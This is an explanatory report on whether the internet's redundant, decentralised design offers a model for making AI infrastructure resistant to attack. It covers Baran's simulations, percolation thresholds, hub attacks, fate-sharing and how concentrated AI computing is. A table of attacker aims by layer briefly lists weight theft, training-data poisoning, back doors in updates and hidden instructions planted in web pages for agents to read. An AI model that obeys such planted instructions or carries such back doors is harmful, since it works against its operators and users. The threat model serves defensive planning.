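# Internet Architecture as a Precedent for Attack-Resistant AI Infrastructure

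## The claim about the internet and the parts of AI infrastructure

The internet is a worldwide network of computer networks run by tens of thousands of companies, universities and public bodies, and nobody runs the whole. It can keep working when parts of it fail, and it has a reputation for being hard to destroy. AI infrastructure is the facilities, power, chips, networks, stored models, serving software and agent protocols needed to train and run AI systems. Engineers and policy writers have begun to ask whether it could be as resilient as the internet, and which of the internet's features it would need to share.

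### How the internet carries data

A computer that sends a photograph over the internet first cuts it into packets, which are small blocks of data, each labelled with its destination address. A router, a machine that joins several links, checks the address on each incoming packet, looks up which link leads towards it, and passes the packet on. A packet may cross a dozen routers, and packets from the same photograph can take different routes. The receiving computer puts them back in order, and the sending computer resends any that went missing.

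A protocol is a set of rules that both ends of an exchange follow, such as how to format an address or acknowledge a packet. A network operator is an organisation that runs a group of routers and links, such as a telephone company, a cloud provider or a university. Operators agree to exchange traffic, so a packet can cross the networks of several owners who answer to no common authority.

The main dates are these:

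- **Early 1960s:** Paul Baran, at the RAND Corporation in the United States, designs a network with spare links to survive a nuclear attack. In 1965 Donald Davies, in Britain, independently arrives at the same way of sending data in blocks and soon names the blocks packets.
- **1969:** The US Defense Department's research agency connects the first four sites of ARPANET, an early packet-switched network.
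- **1974:** Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn publish a protocol for joining separate packet networks. Engineers later split it in two: IP, which covers addresses and forwarding, and TCP, which runs on the computers at either end and covers ordering and retransmission.
- **1983:** ARPANET changes over to TCP/IP.
- **1995:** The US government retires its NSFNET backbone, and commercial operators take over its long-distance traffic.

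### The claim, and a doubt about it

The strongest version of the claim is that a network with many paths, many owners and no centre is hard to attack and easy to keep running. If an attacker cuts one link, traffic takes another route. To separate two places, the attacker has to find and cut every route between them, and keep them all cut while crews work to repair them. A court order, a stolen password or a bankruptcy affects one operator while the others keep running, and there is no headquarters whose destruction would stop the network. Operators also build spare routes for ordinary commercial reasons, so defenders pay less for much of their protection.

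Amund Kvalbein of the consultancy Analysys Mason comes close to this version in *Why the inventor of Ethernet ate his magazine column on stage* (2025), which argues that attackers have no single connection point or control centre to aim at. The title refers to Robert Metcalfe, who predicted in 1995 that the internet would collapse and ate his column, blended with water, when it did not. Kvalbein also cites cable cuts in the Baltic Sea in 2025, which had very little effect on performance because traffic had other paths. But he notes that in 2006 an earthquake off Taiwan damaged eight submarine cables and caused massive disruption in the region. The earthquake and the failed forecast do not show how well the network would withstand an adversary who looks for its weakest point.

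Cerf and Mallik Tatipamula of the telecoms company Ericsson draw lessons for AI in *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM. They list seven: simplicity, layers with stable interfaces, a simple core with the intelligence at the edges, open standards, fault tolerance, growth by small additions, and neutral governance. For fault tolerance, they call for an AI counterpart to TCP's retransmissions, with backup agents and "self-healing protocols". On governance, they observe that no company or government owns TCP/IP, whereas a handful of large companies control AI, and they propose an AI standards body modelled on the one that writes the internet's protocols.

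The lesson about governance applies to AI more easily than the lesson about retransmission. A resent packet is an exact copy, and the receiver can check it for damage with simple arithmetic. There is no such check for an AI system's answer to an open question, and a backup agent built on the same model may well repeat the first agent's mistake.

Others draw different lessons from the internet. The OpenAI Foundation, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, groups the internet with fire and electricity as technologies that became safer as societies built institutions around them. For fire, these were hydrants, building codes and professional brigades, so on this view safety depends at least as much on what surrounds a technology as on its design. Maarten Botterman, in *The Future of Resilience in the Age of AI*, an essay for the Marconi Society, argues that prevention is no longer enough and that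 planners should aim for quick recovery and systems that degrade gradually.

In November 2023, the US National Science Foundation funded a two-day workshop on whether the internet could survive large catastrophes. In the 2024 workshop report, *Towards Re-architecting Today's Internet for Survivability*, network researchers Bustamante, Willinger and colleagues write that they believe the architecture that kept the internet robust in the past will not provide the robustness people now expect. They say the internet grew from a research network into critical infrastructure on the assumption that it would.

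Their speakers gave several reasons. Stefan Savage, a security researcher, argued that economic forces favour centralised designs, which are simple and cheap but magnify the effects of any failure. David Alderson of the Naval Postgraduate School pointed out that routing can work perfectly while the services people rely on are down. David Woods, who studies how complex systems fail, described a pattern known as "robust yet fragile", in which a system withstands the disturbances its designers anticipated but collapses under one they did not. On that view, the internet's forty good years are evidence that it can withstand the kinds of shock it has already faced, but only weak evidence that it can withstand others.

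The report is an editorial summary of talks, with few measurements to support its central judgement, and the participants did not agree on everything. Alderson disputed the organisers' view that the internet had become critical by chance, arguing that many technologies start as conveniences and become necessities in the same way. But the doubt about today's internet matters for anyone who wants to copy it, because its present form is a poor template if it has drifted from the design that earned its reputation.

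### Robustness, resilience, antifragility and the offence-defence balance

Suppose a ship's anchor severs the main cable between an island and the mainland.

Robustness is the ability to keep working unchanged under a given disturbance. If one of an island's cables is cut and a second has room for all the traffic, routers move the packets to the second cable and the islanders notice nothing. Robustness depends on the disturbance, so an island that is robust to one cut may still lose its connection after two.

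Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions going under damage and to recover afterwards. The island would be resilient but not robust if it had only a slow satellite link in reserve. Payments and hospital records would still get through, but video would not work until a repair ship restored full service some days later.

A system is antifragile if it gains from shocks, up to some size, instead of just surviving them. The island's network would be antifragile if the accident led the operators to lay two more cables by different routes, and the island ended up better off than if the anchor had missed. Kvalbein notes that the Taiwan earthquake made people more aware of how much submarine cables matter, but awareness alone does not show that the network gained more than it lost.

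Writers use "resilience" loosely. Bustamante and colleagues report that Woods identifies four meanings of the word: rebound after a shock, robustness, the ability to stretch when events go beyond what designers planned for, and the ability to keep adapting over long periods. Someone who calls the internet resilient may mean any of these, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The offence-defence balance is the relative cost of attacking something successfully and of protecting it. Suppose one cut costs the attacker *a* and one cable costs the defender *d*. With *k* cables on separate routes, the attacker must spend *ka* to isolate the island, and the defender has spent *kd*. The ratio is still *a* to *d*, so extra cables raise both sides' costs without changing the balance. The balance shifts towards defence if revenue from ordinary traffic pays for the cables, or if the attacker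 has to make every cut before the first repair is complete. It shifts towards attack if all *k* cables come ashore on the same beach, where a single strike can cut them all. The strong form of the claim therefore depends as much on who pays for the spare paths, and whether they are really separate, as on how many there are.

### What an attacker could want from each layer

Attackers have more than one reason to target the several layers of AI infrastructure, whereas a cable has only one obvious use for a saboteur. The US standards agency NIST (2025) has published a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems. According to the OECD's summary, it sorts attackers' goals by the property they aim to violate (availability, integrity or privacy) and adds misuse for generative AI. In a presentation, Vassilev, a co-author, defines availability attacks as disrupting timely and reliable access to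 a model, integrity attacks as causing incorrect output, and privacy attacks as extracting information such as details of the training data.

For a whole infrastructure, these become four aims: to stop it, corrupt it, steal from it, or misuse it. Misuse means using a working system for purposes its owner forbids. Theft now includes model weights as well as data. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

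Serving software receives users' requests, runs the model and returns its answers. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software, websites or other agents, and agent protocols are the rules by which they exchange messages and connect to their tools. The table gives examples of what an attacker might do at each layer.

| Layer | Stop | Steal | Corrupt | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
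| Facilities | Set fire to a building or disable its cooling | Carry off servers or drives | Tamper with machines from inside | Run hidden jobs on the owner's machines |
| Power | Damage a substation | Infer activity from electricity use | Feed false readings to grid controllers | Swing a site's demand to upset the grid |
| Chips | Destroy or blockade a factory | Copy designs or divert shipments | Insert a flaw during manufacture | Train forbidden models on diverted chips |
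| Networks | Cut fibre or flood links with traffic | Intercept data in transit | Announce false routes | Relay attacks on third parties |
| Stored models | Delete every copy | Copy the weights | Alter the weights or poison the training data | Run a copy with its safeguards removed |
| Serving software | Overload or crash it | Take users' prompts and access keys | Slip a back door into an update | Trick a model into forbidden help |
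| Agent protocols | Flood agents with requests | Take credentials and private files | Hide instructions in a web page that an agent will read | Set agents to fraud or intrusion |

Having many paths and no centre addresses the first of the four aims, but it does much less for the other three and sometimes makes matters worse. An operator who keeps model weights at five sites instead of one is safer against fire, but gives thieves five places to try. A network built to deliver every packet also delivers malicious ones. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program, meant to gauge the size of the internet, that copied itself through flaws in email software and weak passwords. The program relied on working links to spread, and by Kvalbein's account it disabled as many as 10% of the computers then connected.

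Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet*, trace this weakness to the internet's design. The end-to-end principle keeps the network simple and leaves complicated work to the computers at its edges. Anyone can therefore try a new service without permission, but the network has no "immune system", and the machines at the edges cannot update quickly enough to keep up with automated attacks. They propose decentralising the internet again and adding active defences, so they treat the lack of a central controller as worth keeping but not as protection in itself.

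The power layer also differs from the internet, as Steven Low, a Caltech engineer, explained at the NSF workshop. Routing algorithms direct packets, and storage throughout the internet can hold them. Electricity flows according to physical laws, the grid has had little storage, and operators must keep generation and demand in balance, which they do under largely centralised control. An AI data centre can therefore have excellent network connections and still depend on a power system that works very differently from the internet.

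### How concentrated AI computing is

The claim presupposes many owners and many sites. For AI, the answer depends on whether one counts companies, buildings or chip suppliers.

A few companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and their share has grown. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates from company disclosures and other records that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match the hardware's peak speed.

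Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they used roughly 6.1 million, a little over a third of the world total of 17.1 million given in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), so most AI computing is outside the leading laboratories. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing they use. They rent it from the big cloud companies and a few others, so a problem at one provider can affect several customers. Google's machines, for example, serve both its own laboratory and Anthropic.

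By site, the picture is more spread out. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the capacity available to computing hardware before cooling and other overheads. These are the five largest:

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon (for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 |
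| Stargate Abilene | Oracle (for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Together they have about 28% of the tracked power, and Colossus 2 alone has about 8%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the 99 sites at 46% of world AI computing on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Losing the largest site would therefore probably remove only a few per cent of the world's capacity.

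The loss could be severe for a single laboratory. New Carlisle's current capacity is about two-thirds of the total Anthropic used at the end of 2025, although Anthropic has since moved to secure more. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Chip supply is the most concentrated part of AI infrastructure. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of AI computing and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. TSMC's expansion in the United States began operating only in 2025. According to Counterpoint Research, TSMC had 73% of contract chipmaking of all kinds in early 2026. A strike on its factories would leave existing data centres running but cut off most replacement chips, and those orders could not be rerouted the way internet traffic can.

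## Redundant paths and the loss of nodes

Traffic can go around damage only if another path exists. Paul Baran, the RAND engineer who designed a network to survive a nuclear attack, calculated how many spare links this requires and found that surprisingly few were enough. Around 2000, physicists studied the same question mathematically for networks in general and found that the answer depends on which nodes fail. A node is any point where links meet. Depending on the map, it may be a telephone exchange, a router or an operator's entire network.

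### Baran's simulated attacks

In the early 1960s, American planners feared that a Soviet strike could cut the country's communications before the president could order a counterstrike. *Paul Baran, Network Theory, and the Past, Present, and Future* (Yoo, 2019) explains that the telephone system depended on a few important switching centres, and that the usual remedy was to harden them. Baran wanted a network that did not depend on any single centre.

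Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, distinguished three types of network:

- **Centralised:** every station has one link, to a central switch. If the switch goes, no two stations can talk.
- **Decentralised:** several such stars join to form a larger star, perhaps with an extra link or two. An attacker has to destroy a handful of switches. The telephone network was of this type.
- **Distributed:** each station has links to its neighbours, as in a grid or a fishing net, and no station is more important than another.

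Baran measured survival as the percentage of the original stations that were still standing and connected to the largest group of survivors. If an attack on a network of 100 stations destroys 40 and splits the other 60 into separate groups of 45, 10 and 5, the score is 45%, because he treated the smaller groups as useless.

Baran measured a network's density by its redundancy level, the ratio of its links to the minimum needed to join all nodes. Joining 324 stations takes at least 323 links, which is level one, and twice as many links make level two. In a large square grid, every station has four links, but two stations share each link, so there are twice as many links as stations and the level is two. Level three therefore means about six links at each station. Yoo summarises Baran's result as three or four links per node, which is half the correct number, since Baran's own design for a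 switch in a level-four network has room for about eight links.

Baran took as his worst case a uniform attack, in which every station has the same chance of destruction. He chose this over an attack that cuts the network in two, because such an attack would fail if a single link across the dividing line survived, and even a success would leave almost half the stations in one working group. If 32 links crossed the line and each weapon had a 50% chance of destroying its target, the attacker would need 288 weapons, or nine per link, to have a better than 90% chance of cutting them all.

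Baran simulated attacks on an array of 18 by 18 stations, 324 in all. He was interested in how many stations would survive an attack but be cut off from the rest. At a redundancy level of about three, this additional loss was negligible even under extremely heavy attacks.

The curves also had sharp break-points. A network with a given redundancy level held together under increasingly heavy attack up to some point, then deteriorated rapidly. A planner can therefore choose the level to suit the expected attack, and links beyond that level add little. But a planner who underestimates the attack gets little warning, because the network performs well until shortly before it collapses.

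Losing links did less harm than losing stations. When all the stations worked, the links could be out of order half the time with little effect on the network. Even with 40% of the stations destroyed, unreliable links worked almost as well as perfect ones. This made the scheme affordable, because the money saved by using lower-quality links could pay for more of them. Baran proposed low-power microwave relays on short towers about 20 miles apart, with very little standby equipment.

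Baran's favorable results depended on two assumptions. He assumed that every link and station had enough capacity for any traffic it received, so he counted two stations as connected if any path survived between them. He also assumed that damage to each station was independent of damage to the others. Baran (1962) had stated the second condition explicitly in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, writing that extra links bring an exponential return only if disturbances strike each one more or less independently. If five links each have a one-in-ten chance of failing independently, the chance of losing all five is one in 100,000. If all five cross the same bridge, and the bridge has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing, the chance of losing them all is at least one in ten.

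### Choosing the path after the damage

Spare links are of little use if the switches cannot route traffic over them. In many networks of Baran's time, engineers chose a few separate paths between each pair of stations in advance, which he called diversity of assignment. He also simulated this method, using the three shortest paths that had no station or link in common. Communication dropped markedly even when the stations or links were only slightly unreliable.

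Suppose a message must pass through ten relay stations, each with an 80% chance of surviving. The chance that all ten survive is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With three separate paths of ten stations each, the chance that at least one path is intact is still only about 29%, because losing one station breaks a whole path even if the other nine survive. A network that chooses its path after the damage can join the first half of one route to the second half of another, and can use stations that were on none of the planned routes. Baran called the ideal form of this "perfect switching", which fails only if no path exists.

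A map of a network's links is a poor guide to whether the network will survive damage. In the fifth volume of his series, Baran describes a large communications network known as the "spider web". It looked like a dense mesh, but its switches could not pass traffic between most of the crossing lines, so it behaved like separate networks laid on top of one another. Buyers of cloud services or network capacity today can overestimate redundancy if they count the lines on a diagram without checking which ones their traffic can use.

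Baran compared good switching to a driver who meets a traffic jam on the way to work, tries another street, and remembers it if it is quicker. In his scheme, which he called hot-potato routing, every message carried a counter that went up by one at each relay. If messages from San Francisco reach a station over its western link with a low count, that link is a short route to San Francisco, so the station uses it for messages going there. If the link is busy or destroyed, the station immediately sends the message over the next best one. In Baran's simulation of a 7-by-7 array, every station started with an empty routing table, and the network was soon routing traffic efficiently. Stations did not need to report surviving links to a control centre, so an enemy had no centre to attack and no such reports to intercept.

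### Whether the internet was built to survive nuclear war

Many writers repeat the claim that the internet was designed to withstand nuclear war. *Guiding the Self-Organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* states that TCP/IP "was designed to resist nuclear warfare", and *Towards attack tolerant networks* gives a similar account of the internet's origins.

The story is true of Baran's project, which the Air Force funded and whose stated purpose was to withstand heavy enemy attacks. People close to the project disagreed about what the network was meant to do after an attack. *Nuclear survivability* (Bellovin, 2005), a post to a network operators' mailing list, gives two accounts. Willis Ware, then in RAND's management, recalled that the aim was a minimal one-way system for sending the launch order. But in a 1960 paper, which Bellovin quotes from the historian Janet Abbate, Baran wrote of helping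 survivors rebuild the economy quickly. By 1964 he was describing a network on which several hundred stations could communicate with one another after an attack, far more than sending a launch order requires.

Nobody built the network Baran proposed. Yoo recounts that Baran persuaded the Air Force to go ahead in August 1965, but the Defense Department gave the job to the Defense Communications Agency, which had no expertise in digital technology. Baran and his supporters chose to cancel the project rather than let the agency mishandle it.

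Unlike Baran, Lawrence Roberts, who was in charge of building ARPANET, wanted to connect the research computing centres that his agency funded. The main design goals were low cost and an average delay below 0.2 seconds, and reliability was secondary. The network only had to stay connected if any one node failed, whereas Baran wanted a network that could lose half its nodes. Between 1969 and 1977, the average ARPANET node had between 2.00 and 2.46 links. That is a redundancy level of little more than one on Baran's scale, and he had recommended three.

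ARPANET adopted two of Baran's ideas, packets and independent routing at each node. Roberts heard of Baran's work partly through Donald Davies, who wanted packet switching for economic efficiency. Survivability became a higher priority again in the design of TCP/IP, which also had a military sponsor, but there it meant keeping communication going when equipment fails. It did not add the redundant links that ARPANET lacked. The internet therefore inherited Baran's routing method but not his dense mesh. His simulations show what a dense mesh can withstand, and they are not evidence about a sparser network that uses the same kind of switching.

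### How many nodes can fail at random

Baran found his break-points by simulation. Percolation theory, a branch of physics and mathematics, explains why they are sharp. Albert-László Barabási's textbook *Network Science* introduces the theory with pebbles scattered at random on the intersections of a grid. Neighbouring pebbles form a cluster. As the number of pebbles grows, the clusters stay small until the pebbles reach a certain density, then abruptly merge into one that spans the grid. Removing nodes from a network is the same process in reverse.

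Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, calculated when a network whose links join nodes at random breaks apart. A large connected cluster exists if the node at the end of a randomly chosen link has, on average, more than one other link to a working node, because paths through the network then keep branching. If the average is below one, paths soon end and the network is in fragments.

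The nodes at the ends of links are not average nodes. A node with ten links is ten times as likely to turn up as a node with one, so well-connected nodes count for more. The average number of links at a node reached in this way is

*k* = (mean squared number of links per node) / (mean number of links per node).

One of those links is the one just followed, which leaves *k* − 1 ways onward. If a share *f* of all nodes has failed at random, only a share 1 − *f* of the onward links lead to a working node. The network breaks up when (*k* − 1)(1 − *f*) falls to one, so the critical share is

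*f* = 1 − 1/(*k* − 1).

In a random network, every pair of nodes has the same chance of being linked. The number of links per node follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the mean is four links, the mean square is 4² + 4 = 20. Dividing this by the mean gives *k* = 5, so the threshold is 1 − 1/(5 − 1), or 75%. For random networks, the formula reduces to one minus one over the mean number of links per node, and the review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* gives it in this form. At the threshold, each surviving node has an average of one working neighbour.

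*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) reported a threshold of about 28% from simulations of random networks with the same average of four links, far below the 75% the formula predicts. The 75% figure is more likely to be correct, because a simulation in Barabási's later textbook matches the formula. In that simulation, a random network with two links per node falls apart when about half the nodes have been removed.

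Even in a network with a high threshold, service can deteriorate well before the threshold is reached. In the four-link network with half its nodes gone, the standard equation for random networks puts about 80% of the survivors in one connected group. With 70% gone, the network has not reached the threshold, so it still counts as connected in percolation theory, but the main group holds only about 31% of the survivors. That is about 9% of the original nodes, which would be the network's score on Baran's measure.

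### Networks with hubs

In a random network, most nodes have roughly the average number of links. Many real networks instead have a great many nodes with one or two links and a few hubs, which have far more links than most nodes. In the networks that Barabási and his colleagues call scale-free, the share of nodes with k links follows a power law, meaning it is proportional to 1/k^γ. Early surveys of the internet put the exponent γ at about 2.5.

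Hubs make the mean square very large, which raises the threshold for random failure. For an exponent of 2.5, Cohen and colleagues found that *k* grows roughly as the cube root of the number of nodes. A network of a million nodes then has a *k* of about 100, and more than 99% of its nodes must fail at random before it fragments. *Network Science* applies the formula to a map of 192,244 routers with a measured *k* of 37.91 and gets a threshold of 97%. The threshold is so high because nearly all random failures hit small nodes, which few others depend on.

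An attacker chooses targets deliberately, so Albert and colleagues simulated an attack by removing the best-connected nodes first, in descending order. In their model with hubs, losing 5% of nodes at random left the average distance between the rest unchanged, whereas losing the top 5% doubled it. They repeated the test on a real map of 6,209 networks on the internet and the 12,200 links between them. Removing 2.5% at random had no effect on distances, but removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled them. The map broke into pieces once they had removed about the top 3%.

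Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2001) explained in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* why removing so few nodes is enough to break up the network. Removing hubs eliminates the highest link counts, which lowers *k* and therefore the threshold. It also leaves every link to a hub leading nowhere, which affects the remaining nodes just as random failures would. With an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum of one link per node, their equations put the breaking point at the removal of every node with more than about seven links. Those nodes are only 5.6% of the total, but 38% of link ends lead to them. Removing them also lowers *k* to about 2.6, for which the threshold is also 38%, so the network breaks into disconnected pieces.

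Service suffers before the network breaks apart. The typical distance between nodes grows as the logarithm of the network's size in a healthy random network, but as the square root close to the break. For a cluster of 10,000 nodes, the logarithm to base 4 is under seven and the square root is 100, so messages may have to take very long detours even while the network is still formally connected.

Keeping the layout of a hub-based network secret protects it much less than one might hope, because an attacker can break it up with only partial knowledge. In *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies*, Gallos, Cohen and colleagues (2005) modelled an attacker whose strikes each had only a 20% chance of hitting one of the best-connected 1% of nodes. The share of nodes the attacker had to remove to break up the network was about 25%, compared with practically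 all nodes with no knowledge of the layout and about 7% with full knowledge.

| Network | Share lost at random before it fragments | Share lost if the best-connected go first |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, four links per node (formula) | 75% | not calculated here |
| Power-law model, exponent 2.5 (Cohen and colleagues) | over 99% for a million nodes | about 6% |
| Internet, map of whole networks (Albert and colleagues) | no break at high rates of loss | about 3% |
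| Internet, estimate in *Network Science* | 92% | 16% |
| Power grid, estimate in *Network Science* | 61% | 20% |

Each node on that map is a whole network run by one organization, such as an operator, including all its routers and cables. Removing 3% of the nodes, as in the simulated attack, would mean completely shutting down close to 190 of the best-connected networks, each of which may span many cities. Bombs or cable cuts would be very unlikely to do that, though a fault common to all of an operator's equipment might shut down one such network.

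### Whether the router network has such hubs

Cohen and colleagues assumed that links join nodes at random, subject only to how many links each node has, but engineers do not lay cables at random. *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) argues that this mistake undermines the whole picture of the internet as a network with vulnerable hubs at its centre. David Alderson and his co-authors Walter Willinger and Steven Low took part in the 2023 workshop on the internet's survival.

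Their central point is that the number of links at each node does not determine the shape of the network. Two networks can have the same link counts even if one has its best-connected nodes in the middle, where most traffic must pass through them, and the other has them at the edge, where each serves only its own neighbourhood. Random construction nearly always produces the first kind, while engineering produces the second.

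Two constraints push designers that way. A router can process only so many packets per second, so it can have many slow connections or a few fast ones. Long-distance links are also expensive, so operators combine the traffic of many users near the edge and send it over a few fast lines. The routers in the core therefore have few links, and routers with hundreds of links, if they exist, sit near the users. For example, Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network, joined routers in 11 cities by a sparse mesh of equally fast lines, and none of those routers was a hub.

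Doyle and colleagues compared two small model networks with identical lists of link counts. The network with central hubs could carry 4.89 billion bits per second before its hubs became bottlenecks, while the one modelled on Abilene could carry 576 billion, over a hundred times as much. They then removed routers one after another, choosing those whose loss would do the most damage, and rerouted the traffic each time within the capacity of the remaining routers. The hub-centred network was fragile, as Albert and colleagues would have predicted. The Abilene-based network held up well, and even after substantial damage it carried more traffic than the hub-centred network did intact. By this account, nobody would build the hub-centred network, because it would perform so poorly even when undamaged.

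The evidence is limited because the models are small and Abilene was only one academic network. Commercial operators keep their layouts secret, so Doyle and colleagues relied on measurement studies to argue that the same pattern holds elsewhere. In an operators' discussion headed *The Internet may not be as vulnerable to centralized attacks as previously*, one participant accepted that the scale-free model fails for routers, but said he had seen no refutation of earlier tests on real-world data in which removing hubs seriously damaged the network. He acknowledged that flawed sampling might explain those results.

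Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides tested different things. In *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024) review a large literature with many such contradictions. For example, one group of ecologists found that denser networks of species cope better with extinctions, while another group, studying a different kind of network, found that they cope worse. Following Alderson and Doyle, the reviewers argue that robustness has no meaning until someone specifies the system, the property that should persist and the disturbance. Albert and colleagues removed whole networks from a map and checked whether the rest stayed connected. Doyle and colleagues removed single routers and measured how much traffic still got through. Both results can be right, but the second is the better guide to an attack on equipment, because an attacker destroys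 machines and users need capacity.

Albert and colleagues and Doyle and colleagues both call the internet "robust yet fragile", but they mean different things by the phrase. Albert and colleagues found the fragility in the hubs. According to Doyle and colleagues, the internet copes well with parts that "fail off", or fall silent, because its protocols treat an absent part as normal and send traffic elsewhere, but it copes badly with parts that "fail on", which keep running but do harm. Examples include worms, spam, floods of junk traffic and the hijacking of the control mechanisms themselves. Spare links don't protect against these failures, and Doyle and colleagues credit the internet's robustness more to its protocols and feedback than to redundancy.

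### What the theory assumes

When a line in a power grid fails, its current moves at once to neighbouring lines and may overload them. Percolation theory leaves out this shift in load because it treats each failure as final and local. *Network Science* describes the North American blackout of August 2003, which began when a software bug silenced an alarm in an Ohio control room and operators failed to redistribute power after a line hit a tree. The failure spread until 508 generating units had shut down and some 55 million people had no electricity. With its threshold of 61% for random loss, the grid in the table would look safe from such a small initial failure.

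Two further assumptions matter more for AI. One is that nodes are interchangeable, so the damage depends mostly on how many are lost. This is roughly true of relays, since a packet can go through any router that leads to its destination. But an AI data centre does the computing itself, so losing one can leave work with nowhere to run even if the network is intact. If Anthropic lost the use of the New Carlisle site, good connections to its other sites would not replace the missing chips. A job can move only to a site with enough free chips of a suitable kind and a copy of the model.

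The other assumption is that spare paths are cheap. Six links can join a hub to six outlying nodes. *Network Science* uses a similar network to show the cost of protection. A designer can add links between the outer nodes to keep them connected if the hub is lost, but that doubles the number of links. Baran could accept that cost, and even a redundancy level of three, because his links were cheap radio relays that might be out of order half the time. The equivalent for AI computing is a reserve of expensive chips, with power and cooling, that stands idle or does work its owner can drop at short notice. Operators can reduce the loss from any one strike by dispersing data centres over more sites, but dispersal alone adds no spare capacity. A company that wanted to keep all its services running after losing half its sites would need about twice the computing it uses.

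## Where essential information is kept

A job can move to spare machines only if the information it depends on has survived. Similarly, when routers find a new path around damage, two computers can continue their conversation only if they still have a record of what has arrived and what is missing. That record would be lost if it were kept only in the destroyed equipment, so the internet's designers chose carefully where to keep it.

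### Routers that keep no record of a conversation

Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, explained the reasoning behind TCP/IP, whose architecture he had overseen from MIT since 1981. He wrote that two computers should be able to continue a conversation after a network failure without starting again. The only failure they should notice is a total partition, in which no physical path is left between them.

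A conversation's state is the information it depends on, such as how many packets the sender has sent, how many the receiver has acknowledged, and how many more the sender may send. Some networks of the time kept this state in their switches. To survive the loss of a switch, they had to copy the state to other switches and keep the copies in agreement. This was difficult, and Clark notes that few of these networks had any protection against failure.

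The internet instead keeps the state in the hosts, the computers at either end. Clark called this fate-sharing, because the information about a conversation is lost only if one of the hosts taking part in it fails. If a laptop breaks during a download, its count of received bytes is lost, but no other machine needed it. A router keeps no record of a packet after forwarding it. It keeps a table of routes, but the table describes the network rather than any conversation, and neighbouring routers can supply the information again.

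Suppose a computer is sending a file of one million bytes in packets of 1,000 bytes each.

1. The receiver has acknowledged the first 400,000 bytes. The sender has sent 20 more packets, up to byte 420,000, and keeps a copy of each until the receiver acknowledges it.
2. A router on the path loses power. Eight of the 20 packets have already passed through it, but the other 12 are in its memory and vanish.
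3. The receiver gets the eight packets and acknowledges everything up to byte 408,000. Neighbouring routers notice that the dead router has stopped answering, and they change their tables to send traffic another way.
4. The sender hears nothing about byte 408,001 onwards. After a short wait it resends from that byte, and the packets take the new route. If more packets disappear before the tables settle, the sender waits and tries again.
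5. The receiver puts the bytes in order, and the transfer continues to the end.

The user sees a pause. When the failed router restarts, it doesn't need to recover any information about the transfer, because it never stored any. If each router had instead been responsible for delivering packets and acknowledged them to the machine before it, the sender would have discarded its copies of the 12 lost packets, and neither end could have recovered them.

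Clark gives two arguments for fate-sharing over replication. Replication protects against only a limited number of failures, since three copies of the state are lost if all three switches holding them fail. Fate-sharing protects against any number of failures between the hosts, as long as a path between them eventually exists. It is also much easier to engineer, because there are no copies to keep consistent.

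Even with fate-sharing, two computers can communicate only if a working path connects them. Clark points out that some networks built with TCP/IP had plenty of spare routers and links, while others saved money by relying on a single connection whose failure could split the network in two. Relying on the endpoints to resend lost packets is also inefficient, because a resent packet may have to cross the whole route again. Clark thought this was tolerable if the network lost one packet in a hundred, but not if it lost one in ten.

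Later additions have put some essential state back into the network. *The Internet Runs on Names* (Huston and Zhang, 2026) describes how a shortage of addresses in the 1990s led to network address translation, which lets many devices share one address. A translator must keep a table of which device each connection belongs to. If it loses that table, connections can break even though the machines at both ends are working and a path between them exists.

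### More trust in hosts, and the order of Clark's goals

According to Clark, the drawback of this design is that it places more trust in the hosts. If the software that orders and acknowledges data fails on one host, the programs on that machine cannot communicate. Badly written software can also harm the network for everyone else. The designers tolerated this at first because the early experiments involved a small number of hosts that they could control. By 1988 the problem had occasionally become serious, and Clark acknowledged that the method, which was chosen to make the network robust, made it less robust when hosts misbehaved.

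Clark lists seven goals, in order of importance, under the general aim of connecting existing networks:

1. Communication continues despite the loss of networks or gateways, as engineers then called the routers between networks.
2. The internet supports several types of communication service.
3. It accommodates a variety of networks.
4. It allows distributed management of its resources.
5. It is cost-effective.
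6. Attaching a host takes little effort.
7. Operators can account for the resources that people use.

Survivability comes first because the network had a military purpose, and accountability comes last because wartime commanders care more about using resources than recording who used them. Clark adds that a commercial network would reverse the positions of these two goals, and that a different order would have produced an entirely different architecture.

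The list includes no security goals, such as keeping information secret, resisting a malicious host, or letting one network check another's identity. The designers expected a hostile environment, but the only hostility the list covers is the loss of equipment. Robert Morris released his self-copying program in November 1988, three months after Clark's paper appeared.

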